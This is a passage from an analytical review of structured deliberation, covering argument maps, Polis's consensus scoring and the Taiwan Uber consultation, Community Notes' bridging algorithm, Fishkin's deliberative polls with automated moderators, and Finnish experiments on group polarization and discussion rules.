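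Other experiments found larger drawbacks. According to *Reason Against the Machine* (2021), a review of mass online deliberation, users of argument maps have reported worse mutual understanding than users of more conventional platforms, and found the maps harder to use and less effective for collaboration. In another trial, users needed a lot of help from moderators to fit their ideas into the format, and ordinary conversation moved off the platform. Losing that conversation is a serious problem for a norm enforced by software, because the norm then governs only the discussion people are willing to have on the platform. Some designers have responded by adding ordinary comment threads to their maps.

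The 2013 review *Online Deliberation Design* describes the same trade-off for structured forums generally. Several studies found that more structure led to more deliberative behaviour. But when organizers in Hoogeveen, the Netherlands, ran two live forums, the more restrictive one attracted fewer posts. Designers also often hear that participants find structure oppressive.

These trials did not report whether map users could state an opponent's reasons accurately or weighed evidence against their own view more fairly. The closest evidence on understanding is users' own reports, which favoured conversation.

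### Letting a language model draw the map

If people leave because they have to sort their claims into categories, a language model could do the sorting. *Guided Sensemaking* (2026) presents an AI agent that reads a discussion, picks out claims and premises, and links them by support or attack in a graph. It also describes two earlier systems. Anastasiou and De Liddo used a language model to turn meeting transcripts into simplified IBIS maps for the discussion platform BCause. Bhatia and Sukthankar sorted a large collection of Polis comments by topic, clustered them, and had a model write a position for each cluster, producing an argument tree.

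Software like this could do much of the work that took the Italian team 160 hours. Klein thinks text-similarity tools can already find most duplicates. But a person or a model still has to decide whether Tom's sofa is a separate point, and participants may not notice when a model gets it wrong. Automation could also remove the benefit of mapping along with the work. If Priya argues better on a map because she has to separate her evidence from her suspicions, she gains nothing when a model does it for her after she has posted.

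### Polis: votes without replies

Polis removes much more of the conversation than a map does. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) describe the platform, which they began developing in 2012, in *Polis*. An organizer posts an open question, participants submit short statements, and everyone votes "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each other's statements one at a time. There are no threads, so nobody can take the discussion off topic or pile onto an opponent. Participants who object to a statement can vote against it or write another. The software chooses which statement each person sees next partly at random, favouring those that are new, attract agreement or help to tell participants apart.

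The votes form a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. An "agree" counts as 1, a "disagree" as −1 and a "pass" as 0. Nobody votes on everything, so the software fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. It drops anyone who has voted fewer than seven times. It then uses principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the two dimensions along which people's votes differ most, and plots each person on a map of those dimensions. It sorts nearby points into two to five opinion groups, using whichever number separates them most cleanly.

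The groups matter because Polis doesn't have to rank statements by total support. It can rank them by a score called group-informed consensus:

$$C(s) = \prod_{g} \frac{1 + A_g(s)}{2 + N_g(s)}$$

Here $A_g(s)$ is the number of people in group $g$ who agreed with statement $s$, and $N_g(s)$ is the number in that group who voted on it. The fraction estimates how likely a group member is to agree, and the score multiplies these estimates across all the groups. *Group Informed Consensus*, from the Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit that maintains Polis, explains that the extra 1 and 2 make the estimate start at one half when nobody has voted and keep a few early votes from counting too much.

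Suppose 1,000 people fall into one group of 900 and another of 100, and everyone votes on two statements.

| | Agrees among the 900 | Agrees among the 100 | Overall support | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First statement | 890 | 20 | 91% | 891/902 × 21/102 ≈ 0.20 |
| Second statement | 600 | 70 | 67% | 601/902 × 71/102 ≈ 0.46 |

The first statement wins easily under majority vote, but the second wins under group-informed consensus because most people in both groups accept it. Ranking content by support from people who usually disagree, instead of by total support, is called bridging. It is used here to prevent a tyranny of the majority, and even a small group can push a statement far down the ranking if its members unite against it.

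A statement with no votes would score 0.25 in this conversation, higher than the one with 91% support. Scores also shrink as the number of groups grows. If 70% of every group agrees, a statement scores about 0.49 with two groups and 0.17 with five, so scores from different conversations aren't comparable. The score also depends on how the software draws the groups. If it had put all 1,000 people in one group, the first statement would have scored 0.91 and the second 0.67.

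*Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) instead measures consensus by a statement's lowest approval share in any political group. The two measures can rank statements differently. For example, everyone in one group and half of another might support one statement, while 70% of each group support a second. The first statement scores slightly higher on the product of the shares (0.50 to 0.49), but the second scores much higher on the lowest share (0.70 to 0.50).

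The map is also open to doubt. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) points out that principal component analysis was not designed for the yes-or-no data Polis collects. Two dimensions also leave out much of the variation in votes. In the Taiwanese consultation on Uber, they captured about 28% of it, so two people who appeared side by side could still have disagreed about a lot.

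A more practical worry is that the statements everyone accepts may not need discussion. *Probably Approximately Consensus* (2026) argues that a search for common ground should give more weight to the issues that matter most in the discussion. In 2025, residents of the county around Bowling Green, Kentucky, used Polis to suggest ideas for a 25-year plan. More than 80% of respondents agreed with 2,370 of the 3,940 ideas, which is encouraging, but officials can't tell from such a long list what to do first. Small and colleagues acknowledge that Polis is not good at setting priorities, and have considered letting participants mark the statements they care about.

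### Uber in Taiwan

The best-known use of Polis was in vTaiwan, a public consultation process that grew out of Taiwan's 2014 Sunflower Movement and drew on a community of civic-minded programmers called g0v. In 2015, its facilitators asked whether and how Uber should operate there. They invited taxi drivers, Uber drivers and passengers, and advertised on Facebook to reach a wider range of people. Close to 2,000 people took part, and about 100 of them submitted nearly 200 statements. Moderators removed unclear, irrelevant and repetitive statements, and the software dropped people who had cast too few votes, leaving 98 statements and 1,238 participants.

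The participants split into two groups. The pro-Uber group praised the service and thought Uber was sufficiently regulated, while the anti-Uber group complained of unfair competition and lax rules. Both wanted fair regulation, better taxis and liability insurance for drivers. Wording strongly affected whether people agreed. The anti-Uber group tended to reject the claim that taxi drivers "have bad manners", but didn't dispute that taxi services could improve. The groups agreed that safety came first but disagreed about whether Uber drivers were safer. This resembles the meta-consensus Niemeyer and Dryzek described, in which opponents accept the same values but want different policies.

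The consultation's effect on policy is harder to establish. Small and colleagues credit Polis with directly affecting legislation, and vTaiwan's organizers have said that 80% of the 26 technology issues they discussed led to government action. Both have an interest in the platform's success, and the government could have acted without it. In vTaiwan, the Polis vote came before face-to-face meetings and the drafting of any law, so its contribution is difficult to isolate.

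Its influence also had limits that no scoring rule could remove. Ministers and legislators did not have to adopt what participants agreed on, and the 26 issues all concerned technology, where officials may have had fewer settled commitments to defend. The participants were volunteers, not a random sample, so an official who disliked the result could fairly question whether it represented the public. Moderators also had discretion, because their decisions and the participants' own choices determined which statements people could vote on. Small and colleagues concede that the method relies on benevolent moderators.

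### Community Notes

Community Notes applies bridging to factual corrections. Volunteers write short notes adding context to posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate the notes. When the system was called Birdwatch, an early version recommended a note if 84% of its ratings were "helpful", which left it open to coordinated voting. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the replacement, which predicts how rater $u$ will rate note $n$ on a scale from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful):

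$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

The first term, $\mu$, reflects how generous raters are in general, and $i_u$ reflects how generous this rater is. The software infers a viewpoint for each rater ($f_u$) and each note ($f_n$) from past ratings. If the two viewpoints fall on the same side, their product is positive and the model predicts a higher rating. The last term, $i_n$, is the helpfulness that neither generosity nor a shared viewpoint explains, and it largely determines whether the note appears. Unlike Polis, which sorts people into groups, this model places them on a continuous scale, so the result doesn't depend on where a boundary between groups is drawn.

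Suppose $\mu$ is 0.3, all raters are equally generous, and 90 of them have a viewpoint of +1 while 10 have −1. The 90 all rate one note helpful and the 10 all rate it unhelpful. The equation fits these ratings exactly if $f_n$ is 0.5 and $i_n$ is 0.2. On a second note, 80% of each side give a helpful rating, so its $f_n$ is 0 and its $i_n$ is 0.5. According to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026), X requires an $i_n$ of at least 0.40, an $f_n$ between −0.5 and 0.5, and some further checks. The first note would therefore fail despite its 90% support, while the second could pass with 80%.

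The example leaves out a penalty that pulls scores toward zero, most strongly for notes with few ratings. Laprevotte calculates that the penalty has the same effect as adding about nine ratings of zero helpfulness to every note. To reach 0.40, a note with 10 ratings therefore needs an average rating of 0.76 after the adjustments for generosity and viewpoint, while a note with 100 ratings needs 0.44.

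The notes that do appear seem good. Wojcik and colleagues found in survey experiments that notes chosen by the algorithm made readers less likely to agree with misleading claims. They also found that people who saw notes on Twitter were less likely to share the posts. Laprevotte cites later studies in which notes cut resharing by 45–62%, and one in which medical professionals judged 98% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines accurate. Claims about vaccines may be easier to check than claims about a politician's motives, so the 98% figure may not apply to notes on other topics.

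Community Notes does much worse on speed and coverage. X publishes about 9% of proposed notes, on average 26 hours after the original post, when most people who will ever see the post have already seen it. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) followed 437,396 notes written up to July 2024 and found that X displayed 10.0% of them, but that 30.2% of those later disappeared as more ratings came in, so only about 7% of all the notes appeared and stayed up.

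*Fact-check?* (2026) measures how often volunteers' notes cover false posts, using 19,042 posts that people had asked X's chatbot, Grok, to check. Volunteers had written critical notes on 25.4% of the posts Grok judged false, and X displayed one on 27.5% of those. If Grok's verdicts are right, X displayed a critical note on about 7% of the false posts.

Waiting for opponents to agree will always slow a system down, but a lack of ratings also delays notes. Laprevotte examined 529,847 notes that had passed the model's other checks and fell short only on $i_n$. About a third of them would eventually have passed if they had kept receiving similar ratings, but many notes stop attracting ratings within a day or so. He proposes publishing a note once the evidence for it is stronger than the evidence behind several notes that X has already published. Replayed on data from November 2025 to August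 2026, his rule would have added 35,945 notes. For notes that both systems published, it would have published them a median of only 0.9 hours sooner.

Looser rules might also be easier to abuse. Laprevotte cites simulations in which a coordinated 5–20% of raters could suppress helpful notes, and research showing that accounts can fake cross-party agreement to get a note published. Meta, which adopted a version of the system in 2025, published only 6% of proposed notes and decided not to extend the system to more countries because it was too slow and too vulnerable to manipulation.

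AI systems have been writing notes on X since July 2025, although people still rate them. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) reports that 59% of posts with a helpful note have at least one written by AI. Most of the helpful AI notes are on posts where no human had proposed a note. This widens coverage, but more notes also require more raters. Researchers have also had models merge competing notes into a single "supernote", much as other AI systems write common-ground statements.

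### Finding agreement and improving understanding

Polis showed that taxi drivers and Uber supporters agreed about insurance, though they may well have agreed before using it. This finding was useful to the people writing the rules, but it isn't evidence that either side came to understand the other. To test that, researchers would need to ask participants to predict the other group's answers before and after using Polis, and compare the results with those of people who hadn't used it.

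The platform's designers hope to improve understanding. The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups* describes how participants can find their place in the range of opinion and read the statements that best represent people who think differently. Whether participants do this, and what they learn from it, is a separate question. Small and colleagues said in 2021 that no study had compared how people behave when they see the full map, a simpler display or no results. They had also found that the full map puts some people off.

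Another difficulty is that Polis shows results during the vote. Someone who sees that both groups support a statement may agree with it for that reason, so Polis may produce some of the agreement it finds. The Computational Democracy Project's *Criticisms of the Methodology* acknowledges that observers have reasonably asked whether Polis is meant to survey opinion or to develop consensus.

Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, distinguish between giving the public a recognizable picture of itself and leading people to reflect on their views. They think Polis and Community Notes do the first but do little or nothing to invite participants to reflect. This seems right about the people who vote and rate. In randomized experiments, Community Notes has also changed what readers believe, which no one has shown for Polis. But those readers learned about a misleading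 post, not about the people who disagree with them. Argument maps make people give reasons, which might encourage reflection, but the trials mostly measured what people wrote and how they felt about the platform.

Language models could at least make the results of a vote easier to understand. Colin Megill, a co-creator of Polis, has said that its conversations take a lot of work to moderate and its reports are often dense. *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023) explored handing some of this work to language models. The models of the time could process only a limited amount of text at once, which reduced the quality of the results. Newer models can process far more, and Jigsaw, a Google unit, has since developed AI summaries of large online discussions.

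*Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) describes a more recent vTaiwan exercise on AI governance. The organizers collected votes on Polis, used ChatGPT to summarize what distinguished the opinion groups, and then brought people together to discuss the five statements that had divided voters most. Opinions moved closer on some of the statements but remained sharply divided on at least one.

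## Deliberative polling and its effect on polarized groups

A deliberative poll surveys a random sample of people before and after they receive a balanced briefing, discuss the issue in moderated small groups and question experts. James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford University, proposed the idea in 1988 as a way to find out what the public would think about an issue given the time and information to consider it properly. Unlike Polis, where participants vote separately, a deliberative poll brings them together for hours or days, with a moderator who enforces norms about how they talk.

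### Why use a random sample?

Fishkin thinks democratic reformers face a trilemma between political equality (everyone's views count the same), mass participation, and deliberation. They can usually achieve two, but only in ways that make the third harder.

A referendum gives every adult an equal vote, and millions take part. But a single vote almost never decides the outcome, so most voters have little reason to study the question, a problem known as rational ignorance. An open town meeting may draw a crowd and produce a thoughtful discussion, but people with strong opinions and free time are more likely to attend. A deliberative poll leaves out nearly everyone, but random sampling gives people a similar chance of being invited, and someone in a group of a dozen has more reason to prepare than one voter among millions.

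### From the first survey to the last

The best-known deliberative poll, America in One Room, took place near Dallas, Texas, in September 2019. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes how the poll worked. NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, recruited 526 registered voters from a panel that represents the American population, and 523 stayed to the end. Before seeing any material, participants rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour).

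Participants then received a briefing with the best evidence-based arguments for and against each proposal on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. A nonpartisan advisory committee and experts with opposing views checked it. The writers avoided the words "Democrat", "Republican", "Trump" and "Obama" so that people would respond to the proposals rather than to the party behind them.

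Over a long weekend, participants discussed each subject in the same randomly assigned groups of about 13. Each group agreed on questions for a panel of experts who disagreed with one another, and could also send questions to neutral fact-checkers. Just before going home, everyone answered the original survey again in private. A control group of 844 people from the same panel answered the survey over the same period but received no briefing and had no discussions. If a news story had changed the country's views on refugees that month, it should have changed the control group's views too.

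The organizers emphasized that everyone's opinion counted and deserved a hearing, and they asked participants to consider the arguments on both sides. Moderators enforced these explicit norms by bringing in quiet members and raising points from the briefing that nobody had mentioned. They were not allowed to hint at their own views or ask for a show of hands on a proposal. More than 90% of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group. No rule required anyone to concede or the group to reach agreement, whereas pragma-dialectics requires the loser of an argument to give way.

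### Reasons to expect the opposite

Many researchers would have predicted that a weekend of deliberation would drive the parties further apart. Partisans tend to accept arguments for their own side and look for faults in opposing ones. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein also describes a "law of group polarization", by which like-minded people become more extreme when they talk to each other, because they hear mostly arguments for the side they already favour and adjust their views to fit in with the group.

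Fishkin and his co-authors thought the design would weaken both effects. Random assignment and the briefing supply arguments from both sides, and private surveys reduce the pressure to conform. People also have more reason to aim for accuracy when they must explain themselves to strangers and believe their views will matter. For feelings, the researchers relied on the contact hypothesis, which holds that contact between groups reduces prejudice when members meet as equals and cooperate on a shared goal with institutional support. Writing questions for the experts gave participants such a goal.

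### What changed in Dallas

The researchers classed 26 of the 47 proposals as extremely polarized. On each of these, at least 15% of Democrats had chosen one end of the scale and at least 15% of Republicans the other, and most members of each party who took a position leaned towards their party's end. After the weekend, the parties' average positions were closer on 22 of the 26. The researchers count 19 of these changes as significant, including one where the gap did not shrink significantly but both parties ended up in favour. The control group hardly changed.

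The averages for six of the proposals show how differently a gap can close.

| Proposal | Democrats | Republicans | Gap between parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.30 → 2.39 | 7.05 → 4.72 | 3.75 → 2.33 |
| Keep protections for people brought to the US illegally as children (DACA) | 8.74 → 9.25 | 4.64 → 6.11 | 4.10 → 3.14 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific trade agreement | 7.16 → 8.56 | 4.24 → 6.15 | 2.92 → 2.41 |
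| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 | 8.31 → 6.34 | 3.26 → 2.57 | 5.05 → 3.77 |
| Give every newborn a government-funded bond | 6.82 → 3.51 | 2.68 → 1.35 | 4.14 → 2.16 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.08 → 7.94 | 3.49 → 2.96 | 4.59 → 4.98 |

Attitude polarization fell, but usually not because the two parties met in the middle. In all six rows, both parties moved in the same direction, and in the first five the gap narrowed because one moved further. Republicans accounted for most of the movement on immigration, and Democrats for most of it on expensive economic programmes. By the researchers' count, only one party moderated on 21 of the 26 proposals. A Republican who wanted fewer refugees might reasonably see the result as a win for the other side rather than a compromise.

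On all 26 polarized proposals, participants who began at 0 or 10 moved closer to their opponents. Some of this would have happened without any discussion. Someone at the end of a scale can move in only one direction, and a person who hovers between 9 and 10 and first answers 10 will often answer lower the second time without having changed their mind. The most extreme members of the control group should have drifted back in the same way, but the participants moved significantly more than the control group on all 26 proposals.

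Affective polarization fell as well. On a feeling thermometer from 0 to 100, Democrats' average rating of Republicans rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' rating of Democrats rose from 20 to 35. The control group's ratings stayed around 20. These are large changes for one weekend, although both parties still felt more cold than warm towards each other. The people with the most extreme policy views warmed the most, but they also started with the lowest ratings, so they had the most room to rise.

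The share of participants who thought that people who strongly disagreed with them had "good reasons" rose from 34% to 54%. This is closer to what Niemeyer and Dryzek mean by meta-consensus than a change in policy preferences would be. But it doesn't show that participants could describe those reasons accurately.

### What lasted

Most of these changes had faded ten months later. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) combined each person's answers on the 26 polarized proposals into one score from liberal to conservative. By July 2020 participants' scores had moved much of the way back, and there was no longer a clear effect compared with the control group. Their warmer feelings towards the other party had largely faded too. They had spent those months in a bitter presidential campaign, so it isn't clear how long the changes would have lasted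 in a quieter year.

The participants seemed more engaged in politics than the control group. They followed the campaign more closely and were more likely to think their political opinions were worth listening to. More of them knew which parties controlled the House and Senate. Just before the 2020 election, Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 28.2 points among participants and by 3.8 points in the control group.

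The people who went to Dallas may already have been more inclined to vote for Biden, so that difference may overstate the weekend's effect. To allow for this, Fishkin and colleagues used the control group to build a model that predicted votes from what people had said in 2019. It predicted most participants' choices about right, and its errors were concentrated among people slightly left of centre, who supported Biden more often than predicted. The researchers estimate that changes in policy views over the weekend raised the chance of voting for Biden by about 2 percentage points overall, and by about 6 points in this middle group. If these estimates are right, these changes explain only a small part of the raw difference.

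The researchers argue that it doesn't matter that opinions drifted back if the aim is to advise a government. Officials want to know what people think once they have considered an issue, and this advice is still useful after the participants return to their usual news sources. That is a good defence of deliberative polls as consultation but, as the researchers accept, it doesn't help anyone who hopes to use them to reduce polarization. A treatment that wears off within ten months would need repeating, and nobody has shown that a second weekend would work as well as the first.

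### A moderator made of software

Flying 500 people to Texas is expensive, and each small group needs a trained moderator, so Fishkin's colleagues at Stanford built a video platform that runs the discussions automatically. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) reports that more than 30,000 people used it between 2018 and 2025, ideally in groups of 8 to 15. The platform counts as a simple AI facilitator, though it leaves many decisions to the group.

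| Norm | Human moderator | Stanford platform |
|---|---|---|
| Let everyone speak | Brings in quiet members | Runs a queue, limits each turn to 45 seconds and privately prompts quiet members |
| Consider both sides | Raises neglected arguments from the briefing | Displays initial pros and cons, and asks the group whether it has covered them |
| Stay civil | Steps in when someone is abusive | Intervenes when it detects uncivil language |
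| Don't press for agreement | Takes no vote on the proposals | Lets the group vote on when to move on, and leaves opinions to the private survey |

A human moderator can't easily prompt people in private. Asking a shy person for their opinion in a meeting room puts them on the spot in front of a dozen strangers, whereas the platform can encourage them without anyone else knowing. Its prompts can also suggest arguments that the group has hardly discussed. This goes further than managing a queue, because it influences what people talk about, and a poor choice of argument could favour one side. Gelauff and his co-authors say they deliberately use fewer interventions than the technology allows, to stay neutral.

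The platform's first large American test was a 2021 poll on climate and energy. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (2025), by Fishkin's team, describes how 962 people deliberated in 104 groups, with 661 others as a control group. The participants' average position changed significantly on 66 of 72 questions, nearly always towards doing more about climate change. On many issues, Republican support for action rose from about 35% to 55% or more. Democrats became more willing to accept new nuclear plants, and most Republicans remained wary of phasing out oil and gas by 2050.

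Only nine of the climate questions met both polarization criteria from 2019, so the researchers based their main analysis on 27 questions that met a looser standard. Participants moved significantly more than the control group on 22 of them. As with immigration in Dallas, the gap closed mainly because Republicans moved towards Democrats. Those who became more worried about climate change, or more convinced that it was a serious problem, moved furthest.

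A year later, participants' views on climate were more closely tied to their votes. Among people who considered the issue most important, those who had deliberated were 10% more likely than the control group to want a Democratic Congress. Among people who considered it unimportant, those who had deliberated were 23% less likely to want one. The researchers see this as evidence that people had started voting on the issues. It might also mean that deliberation had sorted people more neatly into parties, which would not obviously make the parties less divided.

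A further America in One Room poll, held in 2022 with 582 people, covered democratic reforms such as ranked-choice voting and how easy it should be to vote. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), which compares the influence of chatbots with that of deliberative polls, reanalysed some of this poll's data along with data from the 2019 and 2021 polls and a poll about chatbots. Across all four polls combined, the average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points on the ten-point scale, though the effect of the reform poll alone may have been larger or smaller.

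### Software compared with people

A Finnish experiment compares the automated moderator with human ones most directly. Herne and Grönlund's *Good Deliberation Regardless of Mode?* randomly assigned 671 people to meet in person with a human moderator, on Zoom with a human moderator, or on the Stanford platform with the automated moderator. All participants received the same briefing and written discussion rules, and could question experts about drug policy and fuel prices.

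Opinions moved in the same direction and became less polarized in all three formats, and the amount of change differed only slightly. For example, support for legalizing cannabis rose and support for cutting fuel taxes fell, according to Lovio's *671 Finns took part in the Citizens' Parliament*, an account from one of the organizations that ran the event. The automated version was also considerably cheaper. Gelauff and colleagues cite a randomized trial in Nepal, which used audio without video, where online and in-person discussion had mostly similar results.

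This is good evidence that organizers can replace human moderators with fairly simple software without losing the changes in opinion, but much weaker evidence that the software enforces norms as well as a person does. If the briefing and the experts produced most of the change, all three formats would have had similar results even with one moderator far better than the others. A group with the same briefing and experts but no moderator would help show how much of the change came from moderation.

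The comparison may also leave out some benefits of meeting in person. Gelauff and his co-authors say they have not managed to reproduce online the camaraderie that develops over coffee and shared meals. Online participants are also more likely to drop out, and some have no quiet room or are uncomfortable with the technology.

### Who agrees to attend

Inviting people at random doesn't guarantee that the participants will be a random sample. In Finland, the organizers drew a sample of 30,000 people, and about 2% of them took part. People who give up a weekend to discuss politics with strangers may be unusually curious or open to persuasion, in which case a deliberative poll would overstate how much everyone else would change.

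In reply, Fishkin and his co-authors compared the Dallas participants with the control group before the event. The two groups did not differ significantly on five of seven questions about political knowledge, and they were about equally likely to think that their opponents had good reasons or were thinking clearly. This makes it less likely that Dallas attracted only well-informed or unusually tolerant people. But the control group had only agreed to fill in surveys, and no survey question fully measures willingness to travel to an event and argue about immigration.

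### Was it the discussion?

Participants read a briefing, heard from experts, talked in small groups and spent a weekend together, while the control group did none of this. The comparison therefore measures the combined effect of these activities, and people might have changed just as much if they had only read the briefing at home.

Fishkin and colleagues reply that earlier deliberative polls that tested the parts separately found little or no change among people who only received information. They also argue that partisans who read unwelcome facts on their own may become more entrenched. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that the briefing produced the whole effect, but it leaves open how much of the effect came from the moderators' rules and how much from the experts or the shared meals. The timing of the second survey also complicates the result, because participants rated the other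 party just before leaving, when any goodwill from the weekend was probably strongest.

### Whose views prevail

Members of a representative group may still have unequal influence. A lawyer who is used to public speaking may talk more than a cleaner who isn't, and others may defer to the lawyer's views. If so, the final survey would partly reflect the opinions of advantaged members while appearing to represent everyone.

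Moderators and speaking queues are supposed to prevent this, and private surveys let people disagree with a confident speaker without saying so. When the platform's developers evaluated a poll in Japan, they found preliminary evidence that men and women participated more equally than in face-to-face deliberation, and that participation was also fairly equal across income and education levels. But people who speak for the same amount of time can still differ in influence, so a better test would be whether groups tend to move towards the views that their richer and better-educated members held at the start.

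The Dallas sample consisted of registered voters, so undocumented immigrants could not take part in the discussions about whether to make them leave the country, however good the moderation was. Many participants talked about undocumented relatives or acquaintances, which may have helped but did not replace hearing from undocumented immigrants directly.

### Everyone who wasn't in the room

The philosopher Cristina Lafont has raised a more basic objection. If deliberation changes the participants' minds, they no longer think like the public they are supposed to represent, and people who haven't deliberated may see no reason to accept their conclusions. This objection becomes stronger the more a deliberative poll changes opinions.

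*Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* replies that the results show what the whole public, including people who were absent, would think under good conditions. This makes the results informative, but someone who still opposes a policy has not consented to it just because a similar person changed their mind in Dallas. The paper also argues that news coverage can spread the participants' reasons to everyone else, but the researchers admit that hearing about other people's deliberations may have little effect on highly polarized issues, and can backfire.

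Fishkin and his co-authors' preferred solution is to have far more people deliberate, using automated moderators. Fishkin and the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman once proposed a Deliberation Day, on which the whole country would meet in small groups shortly before an election. Software would make this much cheaper, but 30,000 participants over about seven years is still tiny compared with an electorate. Mass events would also bring back the trilemma, since they would probably have to rely on volunteers. Fishkin and his co-authors argue that volunteers needn't be a random sample as long as software places people with different views in each group. That would require enough volunteers from every side, and the people who most dislike the other party may be the least willing to spend a day talking with its supporters.

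## Which parts of structured discussion make the difference

Anyone building only some parts of a deliberative poll into software, such as the rules or the moderator, needs to know which parts changed people's views. A few experiments have varied one or two parts at a time. Their results are easiest to interpret alongside research on groups that had none of these parts.

### How like-minded groups become more extreme

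*The Law of Group Polarization* (Sunstein, 1999) traces research on group polarization to experiments on risk in the 1960s. In one problem, graduate students advised someone choosing between a secure lifetime job and an offer from a new company. They said how likely the company had to be to succeed before the person should take the offer. After discussing a dozen such problems, 12 of 13 groups favored more risk than their members had beforehand. Later researchers found problems that made groups more cautious, such as whether someone with severe abdominal pain should board a plane. The direction of the shift depended on the members' initial views, and groups that started further from the middle shifted more.

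Sunstein gives two explanations. One is that the group starts out knowing more arguments for one side than for the other. Suppose six residents lean towards a lower speed limit on their street, and there are five good arguments for it and five against. Each resident knows three of the arguments for, though not the same three, and they all know the same single argument against, that the buses would be slower. After they talk, everyone has heard all five arguments for and still only one against. They have good reason to be more confident than before, even though nobody has said anything false or reasoned badly.

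The other explanation is social comparison. A resident who thinks she is keener on road safety than most may discover that her neighbours are just as keen, and take a stronger position to stay ahead of them. In studies of risk, telling people what the others thought, with no discussion, produced about half as large a shift as a full discussion did, which suggests that comparison has an effect apart from arguments. Sunstein points out that this isn't conclusive, because other people's opinions are also evidence about the right answer.

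Discourse norms should affect these mechanisms differently. Requiring people to give reasons would do little for the residents, who would only explain their five arguments more fully. Requiring them to consider a delivery driver's view might bring in some of the missing arguments, and so might a balanced briefing. Sunstein credits the organizers' briefing materials for the lack of systematic polarization in Fishkin's deliberative polls. Telling people that no opinion is wrong could reduce the pressure to keep up with the group.

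Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, tested the law of group polarization with 63 people in Colorado. Groups from mostly liberal Boulder and mostly conservative Colorado Springs discussed global warming, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. The groups had no briefing, discussion rules or moderator. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues, and the conservatives became more conservative.

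This shows what can happen without rules, but not that rules would have prevented it, since no group in Colorado had any. Like-minded groups also don't always polarize. *Deliberation in group decisions* describes an experiment in which groups decided how selfishly to divide money. Discussion made people's choices more moderate in both like-minded and mixed groups, and like-minded selfish groups chose less extreme divisions than selfish individuals did. Sharing money differs from forming a political opinion, but the result is a reason not to assume that a group would have polarized without a moderator.

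### The same rules in different company

*Deliberation within and across Enclaves* (Grönlund, Herne and Setälä, 2013) reports a 2012 experiment in Finland that kept the discussion rules the same and varied the mix of opinions in each group. The researchers surveyed people in the Turku region about immigration and excluded those with moderate views. They randomly assigned volunteers to like-minded groups, to mixed groups of four permissive and four restrictive members, or to a control group that only answered surveys. The 207 people who took part in the discussions all received a short factual briefing and written rules about respecting other opinions, justifying their own and staying open to different points of view. A trained moderator read the rules aloud and stepped in if someone dominated or withdrew.

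The researchers measured opinion on a scale from 0 (most restrictive) to 14 (most permissive).

| Participants | Before | After | Change | Change in the matching control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrictive, like-minded groups | 5.05 | 5.73 | +0.67 | +0.50 |
| Restrictive, mixed groups | 4.33 | 6.12 | +1.80 | +0.50 |
| Permissive, like-minded groups | 10.44 | 10.73 | +0.29 | −0.51 |
| Permissive, mixed groups | 9.95 | 9.90 | −0.06 | −0.51 |

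The most surprising result, in the top row, is that restrictive people who talked only to one another became more permissive. Sunstein's law predicts the opposite. Grönlund and colleagues conclude that deliberative norms curb group polarization.

The control group's results make that conclusion look too strong. People who only filled in surveys also moved towards the middle, perhaps because answering the questions made them think, or because extreme answers tend to be less extreme the second time. Restrictive people in like-minded groups moved only 0.17 points further than the control group did. Permissive people in like-minded groups ended up 0.80 points more permissive than the control group's change would predict, which is group polarization. The groups' starting points differed somewhat, so these comparisons are rough, but all four kinds of group moved in the permissive direction relative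 to the controls. It therefore seems more likely that something in the event favoured one side than that norms pulled people towards the centre. The arguments for immigration may have been better, or restrictive views may have been harder to defend aloud in front of a moderator.

The experiment is better evidence about the effect of group composition. People with restrictive views shifted much further when half of their group disagreed with them. The briefing alone probably doesn't explain the changes, because participants in every kind of group learned roughly the same amount, and those who learned more did not change their opinions more. But every group had the rules and a moderator, so the experiment could not measure the effect of either.

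### The same company with different rules

In a second Finnish experiment, in 2014, researchers randomly assigned people on each side of a debate about the status of Swedish to like-minded groups with or without discussion rules. Swedish is the first language of a small minority in Finland but a compulsory school subject for Finnish speakers. *Samtal om svenskan* (Lindell, Strandberg and colleagues, 2018) analysed 187 Finnish speakers who met for two hours, some in person and some by video. All of them read the same neutral briefing.

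The rules asked people to:

- take part equally;
- accept that no opinion is right or wrong and that nobody has the final truth;
- try to give reasons for their opinions;
- treat one another with respect, and be open to other views, including those held elsewhere in society;
- try to put themselves in other people's position.

A moderator made sure that groups with rules followed them. In the other groups, a moderator sat in but did not intervene, so the presence of an observer can't explain the difference.

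| Starting view of Swedish (0–14, higher is more favourable) | Change with rules and active moderator | Change without |
|---|---|---|
| Against (88 people, average 4.15) | +0.32 | −0.25 |
| For (99 people, average about 10.2) | −0.03 | +0.37 |

Without rules, both sides became more extreme, as in Colorado. With rules, opponents of Swedish moved towards the middle and its supporters stayed where they were. Across both sides, polarization rose by 0.31 points without rules and fell by 0.16 with them. *Do discussions in like-minded groups necessarily lead to more extreme opinions?* (Strandberg, Himmelroos and Grönlund, 2019) concludes from this experiment that deliberative norms can prevent polarization in like-minded groups.

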